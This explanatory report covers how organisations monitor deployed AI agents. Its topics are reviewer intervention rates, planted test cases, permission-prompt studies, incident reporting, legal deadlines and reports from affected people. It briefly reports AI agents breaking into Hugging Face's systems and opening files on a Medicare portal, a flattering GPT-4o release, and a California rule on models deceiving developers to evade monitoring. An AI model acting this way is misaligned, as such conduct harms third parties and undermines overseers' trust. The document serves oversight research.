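A separate measure of quality helps show whether interventions fell because the system improved or because users became less attentive. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that interventions by the company's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per Claude Code session between August and December 2025. Over the same months, the tool's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled, which makes a better tool a more plausible explanation than less attentive users. However, Claude itself judged which tasks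 were challenging and whether they succeeded, and employees of the company that makes the tool are not typical users.

### Planting test cases without harming anyone

The best planted cases are closed requests that the agent got wrong, with the names and addresses replaced by fictitious ones. They should vary in difficulty. If every planted case is a gas leak marked "routine", the clerks will catch nearly all of them, and the office will underestimate how many ordinary errors get through.

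A planted case must never turn into a real booking or delay a real one. In the invented office, the procedure could work like this:

1. A coordinator outside the clerks' team keeps the list of planted case numbers, which the clerks can't see.
2. When a clerk decides on one of these cases, the review screen sends the decision to the coordinator and nothing to the booking tool.
3. The booking tool separately refuses any booking for the fictitious addresses, in case the review screen fails.
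4. The tenant's telephone number in the case reaches the coordinator, because a conscientious clerk may well ring it.
5. The screen tells the clerk straight after the decision that the case was a test.
6. At the end of the day, the coordinator checks that no planted case remains in the queue or in a contractor's diary, and removes the tests from the office's statistics.

Anthropic used a different safeguard in an experiment on permission prompts. The researchers changed only the text on the screen, so approving a command that looked dangerous never ran a dangerous command. The housing office could likewise show a false ranking on a live request, but a real tenant would then depend on someone restoring the right ranking in time. That risk is a good reason to stick to closed cases.

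Forty planted cases a month means eight for each of the five clerks, and the rota should allow time for them. The tests should run on busy days too, because otherwise the catch rate would cover only quiet days, when clerks are least likely to miss anything.

The office should tell the clerks in advance that planted cases exist, roughly how many there are, what they are for and who will see the results. It needn't say which cases they are or when they will come. Reporting results for the whole team makes it clearer that the exercise tests the review process, and written rules should limit any use of the results against individuals. The office should also show clerks the errors they missed and explain them, so that they can learn from the exercise.

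Telling people about tests may make them more alert than usual, so the measured catch rate is probably slightly too high. Secret tests would avoid that problem for a while, but the clerks would eventually find out, perhaps by phoning a tenant invented for a test.

### How well reviewers notice errors

Anthropic published discouraging results from its permission-prompt experiment in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it.

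Testers rejected about 17% of the planted prompts early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Each tester saw only one planted prompt, so the decline compares different people. The testers also worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, and developers might take more care with their own projects. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was about to replace these prompts by default with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even with generous allowances for these limitations, a click on "approve" doesn't prove that somebody read the request.

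An earlier study of real decisions had more encouraging results. In 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a tool that helps staff on a child-protection hotline decide which calls to investigate. It shows a risk score from 1 to 20, and for some high-risk cases a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate. A software fault fed some wrong data into the calculation, often zeros in place of records, so some of the scores shown to workers were wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines whether the workers noticed these errors, using data on 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction.

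When the displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, workers chose to investigate almost 60% of the time, compared with around 30% for other cases with the same displayed scores. The later investigations suggest the workers had good reasons. More than half of the underestimated cases they sent for investigation led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

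Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases that the tool marked as mandatory and 57% of those it marked by mistake. They therefore overrode the mistaken ones only nine percentage points more often than mandatory cases overall.

Working conditions may help explain why these workers caught so many errors when the coding testers caught so few, although the studies measure different things and their percentages aren't comparable. De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that the hotline workers had heard the call and could look up the underlying records, which were often right when the score was wrong. The workers had also learned the job before the tool existed. The study doesn't show whether workers who started later would do as well and, because it is retrospective, can't show which of these conditions made the difference.

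The workers corrected for the fault case by case, but there is no sign that this alerted the county to it. The study suggests that they might have spotted the fault itself if the tool had displayed the data behind each score, but it also considers that they might have trusted the display and stopped checking the records. An unusual cluster of overrides in one score range might have been a useful warning if somebody had been looking for one. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish between correcting single outputs as they appear and watching the totals to decide whether the system needs redesign. The clerks in the housing office correct single outputs, and someone else needs time to watch the totals.

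The office could copy the helpful conditions fairly easily. The review screen could show the tenant's message first, and the agent's ranking only after the clerk has chosen their own. New clerks could spend their first weeks ranking requests without the agent.

Experience with a tool also changes how people supervise it. In the autonomy study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the tool run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. Yet interruptions also became more common, from 5% of turns for people with around 10 sessions to around 9% for more experienced users. (A turn is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping.)

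Anthropic thinks that experienced users move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. Tracking only approvals would suggest that these users had stopped supervising, while tracking only interruptions might suggest that the tool had got worse. Anthropic also concedes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and that the default settings push beginners towards approving each action. People who dislike the tool may also give up long before their 750th session, which would leave more satisfied users in the experienced group.

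Many interruptions weren't complaints about errors either. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In another 7%, users had received enough help to carry on alone. Claude assigned these reasons itself, and the figures may not carry over to other fields because software is easier to check than most work. More importantly, the study measures how often people stepped in but not how often they should have, and the permission-prompt experiment suggests that the two can differ greatly.

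### California's disengagement reports

Goodhart's law applies to interventions too, once outsiders use them to judge a company. The best-known example is California, which from 2014 required companies testing self-driving cars to report every year how often the cars had "disengaged", which usually meant that the safety driver had taken control.

Suppose two companies test identical software over 100,000 miles each. One tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt, and they do so 100 times. The other tells its drivers to wait until a crash looks likely, and they take over 20 times. Judged by takeovers per mile, the second company would look five times better, even though its testing is riskier. It could lower its rate further by testing on empty roads.

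California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) warned against such comparisons. Its *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), which announced the final round of results, covers more than 9 million test miles and describes the reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Official accounts also differ on what counted as a disengagement. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) says that the technology had to have failed or safety had to require the driver to take over. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. Companies that read the rule differently would have reported different numbers for the same driving.

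On 28 April 2026 the DMV abolished the reports, saying they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The new rules still count some takeovers, but only when a test driver responds to a system failure that prevents the car from driving reliably. According to the California State Assembly, companies must also report the miles they drive and every time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and needs a person to move it. Most of the new reports cover cars with a deployment permit, including those carrying paying passengers, which the old reports left out.

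During testing, companies must also report hard braking, defined as slowing by at least 3 metres per second, at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more. A computer can check this definition against the car's own data, so the same braking is counted the same way whether the driver is cautious or bold. A company could still lower the count by making its cars brake less readily, so it helps that crash reports arrive with the count.

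Under the new rules, if a driver takes over because the car is drifting towards a cyclist and the company finds no system failure, the event may never appear in a public report. This is a drawback, because precautionary takeovers give engineers useful early warning of problems. A company therefore has good reason to keep recording them for its own use.

The invented housing office could similarly separate the figures it publishes from those it uses internally. If it published the override rate as a measure of the agent's quality, clerks might feel pressure to approve doubtful rankings. It would do better to publish the error rate from its blind audits and keep the override data for finding out what is going wrong.

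## Collecting incident and near-miss reports

Clerks at the invented housing office can override only the requests they see. When a plumber finds water in the wiring of a bathroom lamp, the office will learn of it only if he has an easy way to report it. Suppose the office receives 30 incident and near-miss reports a month from clerks, other staff, contractors, the agent's provider and, occasionally, a security researcher or another landlord. Tenants' complaints arrive through a separate channel.

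A near miss can reveal a danger before it kills anyone. In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance on approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), a crew from another airline had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

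Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that near misses involving AI still have no widely adopted reporting system. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts events that nearly caused harm, while the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers only actual harm. An organisation should collect reports of both harm and near misses for its own use.

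### What to report and on what form

A plumber can't tell whether the agent, an old price list or a clerk caused a bad booking, so the office shouldn't ask him to report "AI incidents". Instead, it could print on every job sheet, "Tell us if the job was more dangerous than described, if this sheet was wrong, or if someone was hurt or nearly hurt."

Sidhu and colleagues offer a template for reports to an outside body. Reporters mark each report as initial, follow-up or final, and can mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. They describe what the system did without explaining why, and give separate figures for harmed users and harmed non-users. In the housing office, the non-users would include a neighbour whose ceiling is dripping from a leak upstairs.

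The template also requires the model's name and version, which a plumber won't know. The office can look these up in the action record if it has the case number, so its own form needs only six fields:

- the case number from the job sheet, or the address and date;
- what happened, in the reporter's own words;
- whether anyone is in danger now;
- who came to harm, or could have;
- when it happened and when the reporter noticed, each marked as known or estimated;
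- how to reach the reporter, if they are willing to say.

Anyone who answers yes to the third question should immediately see a staffed telephone number. Providers and researchers may have much more technical detail, which they can attach.

### Setting severity levels

The office needs to decide quickly which reports come first. It could use four levels, based on the worst outcome that was plausible:

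| Level | Worst plausible outcome | Invented example | First response | Reports in an invented month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Death or serious injury | Leak near wiring ranked as routine | Telephone the household at once | 2 |
| Serious | Illness or major damage | Several days without heating in winter | Same working day | 7 |
| Moderate | Cost or inconvenience | Contractor sent to the wrong address | Within a week | 15 |
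| Low | No real harm | Tenant's name misspelt on a job sheet | Monthly review | 6 |

Under this rule, the wet wiring is critical even if by luck nobody touched the lamp, because the same error in the next flat could kill someone. The office should record the actual harm separately, so that nobody later mistakes two critical near misses for two injuries.

The first rating will sometimes be wrong because the first report is incomplete. Whoever changes it should keep the old rating on record and give a reason. A manager whose own results depend on the number of serious incidents shouldn't have the final say.

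### From acknowledgement to a stated cause

Suppose the plumber sends his report. The coordinator rings the tenant, tells her to leave the lamp off and sends an electrician. The plumber receives an acknowledgement the same day, with a reference number and the name of the person handling the report.

The coordinator then attaches the action record to the report and suspends the record's deletion. The record shows that the tenant wrote "close to the lamp" but the agent's summary left those words out. A search of other recent leak requests finds four that mention lamps or sockets and are still waiting for a routine visit. The office should ring those four households before it investigates the cause.

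"AI error" is too vague a cause to close the case with. A useful statement would be that a prompt change meant to shorten summaries made the agent drop the location of leaks. The evidence might be that the agent kept the location in 48 of 50 replays with the old prompt and in 11 of 50 with the new one. The closing entry should also include what the office changed, how it checked that the change worked and what it told the plumber. If the investigator can't find the cause, they should record it as "unknown" and list the explanations already ruled out, because requiring a cause for every case leads to guesses.

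Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question whether repeated failures with the same origin count as one incident or several. The housing office can avoid choosing by keeping one entry per event and linking entries that share a cause. The five leaks would then be five events with one cause. The repairs manager can count events to see how many households were at risk, and the engineers can count causes to see how many faults they have to fix.

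Organizations can collect incident reports and do little with them. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, traced what hospitals did about known cases of patient harm. The hospitals investigated few of the events they had recorded, and even fewer led to improvements.

### What makes people report

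People often have good reasons not to report problems. A contractor may fear losing work, and a clerk may expect blame for approving a bad ranking. Companies also have legal worries. Sean McGregor of the Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs the AI Incident Database, notes that the accident data a company needs to improve its product is also relevant to its liability. He made the point at NIST's May 2026 workshop, in slides titled *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026).

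US aviation has dealt with this problem for fifty years. After the TWA crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and pilots, paid for the Aviation Safety Reporting System but asked NASA to run it. Pilots, mechanics, controllers and anyone else can send in reports without giving their names to the agency that could punish them.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how NASA handles aviation safety reports. The reporter's details are on a separate strip of the form. NASA uses the strip to contact the reporter if it has a question, then stamps it with the time and returns it as a receipt. NASA keeps no copy of the strip and removes anything else in the report that could identify the people involved. The FAA may not use the reports for enforcement, except those about crimes or accidents, which NASA passes to the authorities with the names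 still attached.

A report also gives limited protection from penalties. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still find that the person broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend their licence if all four of these conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
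- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The receipt provides the proof, so a pilot who has made a mistake has a selfish reason to report it promptly.

NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports since 1976, and the monthly total now generally exceeds 10,000. In February 2026, it received 8,846 reports, including 4,695 from airline and air-taxi pilots and 260 from mechanics, and issued 36 safety alerts. These figures show that people will use such a system on a large scale for decades. There is no comparable system without the protections, so it is unclear how much of the reporting results from confidentiality, the waiver or pilots' professional habits.

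The invented office would find it harder than NASA does to keep reports confidential. It has only five clerks, so removing a name may not hide the person's identity, and a case number identifies the contractor who did the job. Yet the investigator needs the case number to find the action record. A person outside the repairs department, perhaps shared by several landlords, could receive the reports, look up the record and pass on the relevant parts without the contractor's name. The office may need the name in the most serious cases, and it should explain this on the form.

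The office could also promise in writing that nobody will lose work or face discipline over an honest mistake they report within ten days. The promise should exclude crimes and deliberate violations, as the FAA does. It has to cover future bookings, since an office can punish a contractor by not booking them again.

Sidhu and colleagues read the public safety frameworks of 11 AI companies and found an explicit reporting channel in six. Only four clearly described a way for employees to raise concerns or blow the whistle. Companies may have internal arrangements they don't publish, but an outsider who wants to report a problem can rely only on the published ones.

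### How much voluntary reporting misses

The best-known measurement of under-reporting comes from hospitals, and it shows how badly a reporting system can perform in organisations that take safety seriously. Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater ...*, examined the records of 795 patients admitted in October 2004 to three large US hospitals with well-established safety programmes. Because the data are old and come from hospitals, they can't be used to estimate what share of AI incidents goes unreported.

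Researchers compared three ways of finding cases in which medical care had injured a patient. The first was the hospital's own voluntary reporting system. The second was a set of indicators that software calculates from the codes hospitals assign at discharge. The third was a structured review in which trained reviewers searched records for triggers, such as an antidote or an abruptly stopped drug, and investigated further when they found one. A doctor then confirmed each case.

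| Method | Injuries found | Share of the 393 found in total |
|---|---|---|
| Record review | 354 | 90.1% |
| Automatic indicators | 35 | about 9% |
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 1.0% |

According to the breakdown in American Medical News (2011), record review found 14 patients who had needed life-saving treatment and four who had died. None of them were among the four cases reported through the voluntary systems. At one hospital, a separate, more thorough review of the same patients found that the voluntary system had missed everyone with an injury.

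The exact percentages should be read with some caution. The three counts add up to exactly 393, so either no two methods found the same injury or the total includes duplicates. Classen and colleagues warn that large referral hospitals with advanced safety programmes may not be typical. Record review finds only what somebody wrote down, so the true number of injuries was probably higher.

Newer figures are better, but hospitals still miss about half of patient harm events. The HHS Office of Inspector General (OIG) started with 299 harm events among 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018, and 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 of the events, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025). The hospitals had failed to record 49% of the 266, and for another 16% the answer was unclear. In 2012, OIG had put the share missed at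 86%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. In the newer figure, an event counts as recorded if any of a hospital's surveillance systems picked it up, so staff probably reported less than half of the events themselves.

HHS OIG found that staff often didn't regard the events as harm, or said that recording them wasn't standard practice. A clear instruction with examples might fix that, but protection from blame wouldn't. This is another reason for the housing office to ask about what contractors can see instead of using a technical term.

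The office could also borrow the idea of triggers. An emergency visit soon after a routine booking, two contractors at the same flat within a week, or a compensation payment would each be a reason to read the action record. If reviewers found 40 harmful events in a month this way and only four had an incident report, the office would know that its 30 reports covered only a small share of harmful events. The review would still miss events that set off no trigger.

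### Why a rising count is hard to interpret

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* takes these figures from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. It also reports that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counted 435 incidents in a single month at the start of 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. The two collections define and gather incidents differently, so neither measures how often AI causes harm.

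The increase within one database is ambiguous too. Santoro (2026) points out in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that if reported harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, people may be using them twice as much, or reporting or detection may have improved. If AI use grew by 55% in 2025 and reporting stayed the same, the database's figures would mean the failure rate hadn't changed. If use doubled, the rate would have fallen by about 22%. Nobody has a reliable figure for total use, so the count can't show whether systems are failing more often.

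Self-driving cars are an exception, because companies and regulators can count miles as well as crashes. In medicine, Santoro describes three possible denominators: every output a model produces, every decision in which a clinician responds to an output, or every patient visit that involves AI. The same harms would give a different rate with each denominator. In his slides, McGregor proposes the more modest aim of establishing whether exposure and harm per unit of exposure are each rising or falling. He gives self-driving cars as an example of a technology whose use is growing while its harm per mile falls.

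The invented housing office can interpret a rise in reports better than users of a public database can, because it knows how many requests it handles. Suppose reports rise from 30 to 60 in a month when cold weather pushes requests from 20,000 to 24,000. At the earlier rate, 24,000 requests would produce only 36 reports. But the office also started printing a link to the form on every job sheet that month, so the rest of the increase may come from people reporting a larger share of the problems they encounter.

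The trigger review can help here:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 20,000 | 24,000 |
| Incident reports | 30 | 60 |
| Harmful events found by trigger review | 40 | 48 |
| Those events per 1,000 requests | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Those events that somebody had reported | 4 (10%) | 8 (17%) |

In this example, harmful events grew only in line with requests, while the share that people reported rose by two thirds. Together these changes explain why reports doubled (30 × 1.2 × 1.67 ≈ 60), and the agent hasn't become worse. With only four and eight reported events, the difference could easily be due to chance, so the office should repeat the comparison over several months before relying on it. A manager who treated the 60 reports as a failure would discourage the reporting that the new link was meant to encourage.

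The denominator should also match the question. If six of the original 30 reports concern the month's 400 heating failures, the rate is 15 reports per 1,000 failures, ten times the rate across all requests. Heating faults may be more dangerous, or contractors may be more willing to report them.

### Two late discoveries in 2026

Two cases involving OpenAI show how an AI company can be late to learn what its agents have done. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed a break-in to its systems. OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents on 20 July. The dates alone don't show whether the disclosure prompted this discovery, but Hugging Face knew about the break-in before OpenAI did.

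The other case took much longer. On 18 June an OpenAI agent opened files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. At least 44 of those days passed before the company knew. It then took another 10 to 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it found out.

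These delays need different remedies. A company can shorten the second with a rule about who notifies whom and by when, but the rule only helps once somebody has noticed the event. To notice events, the company needs its own monitoring and a way for outsiders to reach it. A contractor whose calendar suddenly fills with cancelled bookings should be able to tell from the agent's identifier whose system is responsible, and find a contact address that people without an account can use.

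### Legal deadlines for reporting

Some incidents must also go to a public authority. Sidhu and colleagues summarise the deadlines in the EU AI Act's Article 73 and in SB 53, a California law for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones:

| Law | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU AI Act | Death | 10 days |
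| EU AI Act | Other serious incidents | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

The EU's "other serious incidents" include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, whether an AI system causes them directly or indirectly. If the baby in case 4417 had become seriously ill in the cold flat, that could have met the definition. The wet wiring would not meet it if nobody was harmed.

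The EU reporting duty in Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, because it is not among the postponed rules in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, so it seems to have little practical effect for the uses in Annex III until the postponed rules apply in December 2027.

Annex III also covers systems that set priorities for dispatching emergency first responders, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Ranking plumbing jobs hardly fits that description, but an agent that decided which gas leaks to pass to the fire service would come much closer.

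Who receives the report depends on how the provider built the system. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that, under the July 2026 amendments, the EU's AI Office alone supervises systems based on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group. The same goes for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* says providers of high-risk systems in either group must report serious incidents directly to the AI Office. Otherwise, reports go to national authorities. The housing agent's provider would need to know which authority to report to before an incident happens, because the two-day deadline leaves little time to find out afterwards.

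California's duty has a different scope. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model or from unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Developers must also report when a model deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody has yet come to harm, provided that the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. Developers send the 15-day reports to the California Office of Emergency Services and the urgent ones to an appropriate authority.

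New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adopts California's definition. An earlier version set a much higher threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The two states' deadlines may differ, so developers need to check New York's separately. Neither state's law would apply to the housing office, because it doesn't develop frontier models.

Short deadlines can conflict with careful investigation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop frontier AI models, warned NIST's workshop against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. Its slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026), also caution that a duty to report does not replace the ability to respond. The Forum's members have an interest in longer deadlines because they would have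 to meet them. Reporting in stages removes much of the conflict. Sidhu and colleagues note that under the European Commission's draft template, companies need to give only a likely cause at first and can leave the definite one for the final report.

A legal duty doesn't guarantee that reports arrive. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals had reported five of 15 harm events that federal or state rules required them to report to an outside body. The sample is tiny, but all 15 events were already in the hospitals' own systems. An organisation with a reporting duty should therefore name one person to check every critical and serious report against the legal definition and to write down the reason whenever a report doesn't meet it.

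## Hearing from the people the system affects

Clerks and contractors can report only what they see. The office has to hear from tenants about a family's second night in a cold flat, or a day's pay lost waiting for an engineer who never came.

Many AI products ask users for a rating after each exchange, but these ratings can't replace reports from affected people. A tenant of the invented housing office might give the agent five stars for replying within a minute, then wait a week for the engineer. The neighbour below, whose ceiling is dripping, is never asked for a rating. Other systems may also affect people who don't use them. A patient may not know that software drafted the doctor's notes, and a job applicant may not know that software filtered out the application before anyone read it.

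Better automatic monitoring can't fully replace reports from the people a system affects. Sidhu and colleagues point out that providers and deployers may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects. Those incidents are found only if the people affected report them.

### Five steps from a harm to a usable report

Before an organisation can learn from a harmed person, that person has to notice the harm, connect it to the organisation's decision, find a way to complain and dare to use it. Someone then has to record the complaint correctly.

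It can be hard for people to notice that a system has harmed them, because they rarely know how it treated others. A tenant who waits a week for a plumber may think this is normal, unaware that someone with the same leak got one the next day. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which participants were unsure whether an algorithm's behaviour counted as harmful, especially when they didn't know what other people had experienced. Slow harms are even harder to notice, because they may not involve a distinct event. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce a single event that anyone would report.

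A tenant who does notice may blame the plumber or bad luck. Like the contractors' form, the complaint form can ask about the repair instead of the AI agent. But the tenant still needs to know that the office could have decided differently and that she can object.

Finding out how to complain takes time, and complaining may feel risky. A tenant who depends on the office for a home has more to lose than a customer who can switch to another app.

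The last step, handling the complaint, depends on the organisation. A clerk who has to choose a category from a menu may file a complaint about a wrong ranking under "contractor late", where people looking for faults in the agent won't find it. Staff may also dismiss the complaint. In *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), users of AI companions (chatbots that act as friends or partners) describe how their complaints were handled. One said that a lead developer answered complaints in user forums by suggesting that the users had caused the behaviour themselves. Another reported filing a formal disability-rights complaint against OpenAI and hearing nothing for over a month. These personal accounts don't show how common such treatment is.

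Sometimes other people speak for the person harmed. In the study of children, the reports of all 1,331 incidents came from journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms, and none included a child's own account.

### When complaints point to the wrong group

Some people are less likely than others to get through these steps. Suppose that 16,000 of the invented office's 20,000 monthly requests come from tenants with permanent leases and 4,000 from tenants with temporary leases, who worry that the office might not renew their leases. In total, 180 requests end in harm, from a ruined carpet to several nights without heating. The trigger review found only 40 harmful events because many harms leave no trace in the office's files.

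| | Permanent leases | Temporary leases |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 16,000 | 4,000 |
| Requests that end in harm | 120 | 60 |
| Tenant notices the harm | 110 | 52 |
| Tenant connects it to the office's decision | 80 | 30 |
| Tenant finds a way to complain | 60 | 15 |
| Tenant dares to complain | 42 | 5 |
| Office records the complaint correctly | 36 | 4 |

Tenants with temporary leases are harmed in 15 of every 1,000 requests, twice the rate of 7.5 for tenants with permanent leases. But the office records only 1 complaint per 1,000 requests from temporary tenants, compared with 2.25 from permanent ones. A manager who saw only the complaints would send help to the wrong group.

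If the office knew that 30% of harms in the first group and 6.7% in the second lead to a recorded complaint, it could divide complaints by these rates to estimate how many tenants were harmed (36 / 0.3 = 120 and 4 / 0.067 ≈ 60). The second estimate would be very rough, because four complaints in a month is consistent with a long-run monthly average anywhere from about one to ten, which would mean between 16 and 150 harmed tenants.

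The table also shows that only five of the 15 tenants with temporary leases who found a way to complain used it, compared with 42 of the 60 with permanent leases. A better web form would do little to close that gap. A real office would see only the first and last rows, and would have to ask tenants about the rest.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn against treating missing data as absence of harm. They recommend writing down the question before counting anything, in the form "Among [people at risk] that [have this exposure], how many [harms] per [period]?" The invented office might ask, "Among tenants with temporary leases who report a heating failure, how many spend more than 24 hours without heating per month?" Writing the question this way makes it clear that four complaints don't answer it. If the plausible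 range for an answer spans more than a factor of 100, Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate, which they count as a valid finding.

Even a real difference in harm doesn't prove that the agent treats the two groups differently, because the temporary flats may have older boilers. The office could check by comparing how the agent ranked similar faults in both groups.

### Combining individual reports

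One tenant's bad week may be an accident, but thirty similar ones probably have a common cause. Dai, Raji and colleagues propose a way to find such patterns, which they call aggregated individual reporting. It has three parts:

- people affected by a specific system report their own experiences with it;
- an administrator combines the reports over time to describe how the system behaves;
- certain findings lead to action.

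The third part makes this different from a suggestion box because it requires someone to act on complaints. For example, if the housing office receives five complaints in a month about leaks near electrical fittings, a rule might require the repairs manager to send all repair requests about such leaks to a clerk.

The administrator can be the organisation that runs the evaluated system (for the housing agent, the provider), an organisation that uses it (the office) or an outsider (perhaps a tenants' association). The provider knows when it changed the model and can reverse the change, but it may define the problem too narrowly or ignore the findings. The office can't change the model, but it can change how it uses the agent and put pressure on the provider. The association can go to the press or to court, but it knows little beyond what tenants tell it and may run out of money. Dai and colleagues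 report that UberCheats, a browser extension they describe as a third-party audit, no longer exists.

One argument for collecting individual reports is that they reveal faults nobody had thought to look for. People know things about their own work, language and circumstances that a test team doesn't. The evidence comes mostly from social media. In April 2025, for example, users' complaints helped to persuade OpenAI to withdraw an overly flattering version of GPT-4o.

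The second claim is that combining reports makes it easier to act on them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank or other company concerned, which has to respond, so individual customers get answers. Researchers who analysed the complaints in aggregate found problematic trends, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted from insights in the database. By contrast, US health agencies search reports of vaccine side effects for unusual patterns, and have discovered several side effects that way.

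Outsiders have combined reports too. In 2020 and 2021 the Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit, collected reports from YouTube users through a browser extension called RegretsReporter. Mozilla found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of the videos people regretted watching, and that people who didn't speak English fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result. FairFare, which collects pay data from ride-hailing drivers, had more effect. According to Dai and colleagues, its statistics helped drivers to organise and led directly to legislation.

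These cases make the argument plausible but don't prove it, because the researchers chose them to support a proposal, and the cases differ in much more than whether somebody combined the reports. Dai and colleagues say they know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) supports a similar idea for governments, recommending mandatory reports from developers alongside voluntary reports from users.

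Social media can't fill the gap, because faults that make shareable posts get more attention there. The flattering chatbot affected nearly everyone and produced funny screenshots. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed severe delusions during weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. National magazines covered the stories, but OpenAI had announced no comparable action. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that these cases were harder to fix than a single faulty update. They also suspect that long personal stories on Reddit showed a pattern less clearly than thousands of shared posts did. A fault that leaves a few hundred temporary tenants without heating would probably attract even less attention.

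Reports collected through a dedicated system have their own biases. Some people may exaggerate or organise a campaign, as happens with online reviews, and others may not know the system exists. The housing office could check a random sample of complaints against its action records to estimate how many are accurate, but this would not show how many problems went unreported.

### A statistical test for groups that report unusually often

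Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) turn part of this idea into a statistical test in a companion paper, *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*. The test checks whether a group accounts for a larger share of the reports than of the system's users. The administrator has to know each group's share of all users, but doesn't need to know who was harmed.

The test looks for groups whose share of reports is more than β times their share of users. To conclude anything about harm, the administrator also has to assume a limit, b, on how much more readily a group reports than average. More exactly, b limits the group's number of reports per actual harm, relative to the average. The following then holds for any group whose share of reports is at least β times its share of users:

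group's rate of harm / average rate of harm ≥ β / b

For example, if a group has 1.75 times its expected share of reports, and no group is more than 1.25 times as likely as average to report a harm, then the first group's members are harmed at least 1.4 times as often as average (1.75 ÷ 1.25).

The test runs continuously as reports arrive, like the anytime-valid test for audits. In one version, each group has a score that starts at 1, and every new report multiplies it by:

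1 + λ × (x − β × group's share of users)

Here x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly each report affects the score, and the software adjusts λ over time. The test raises an alarm when a group's score reaches the number of groups divided by the accepted risk of a false alarm.

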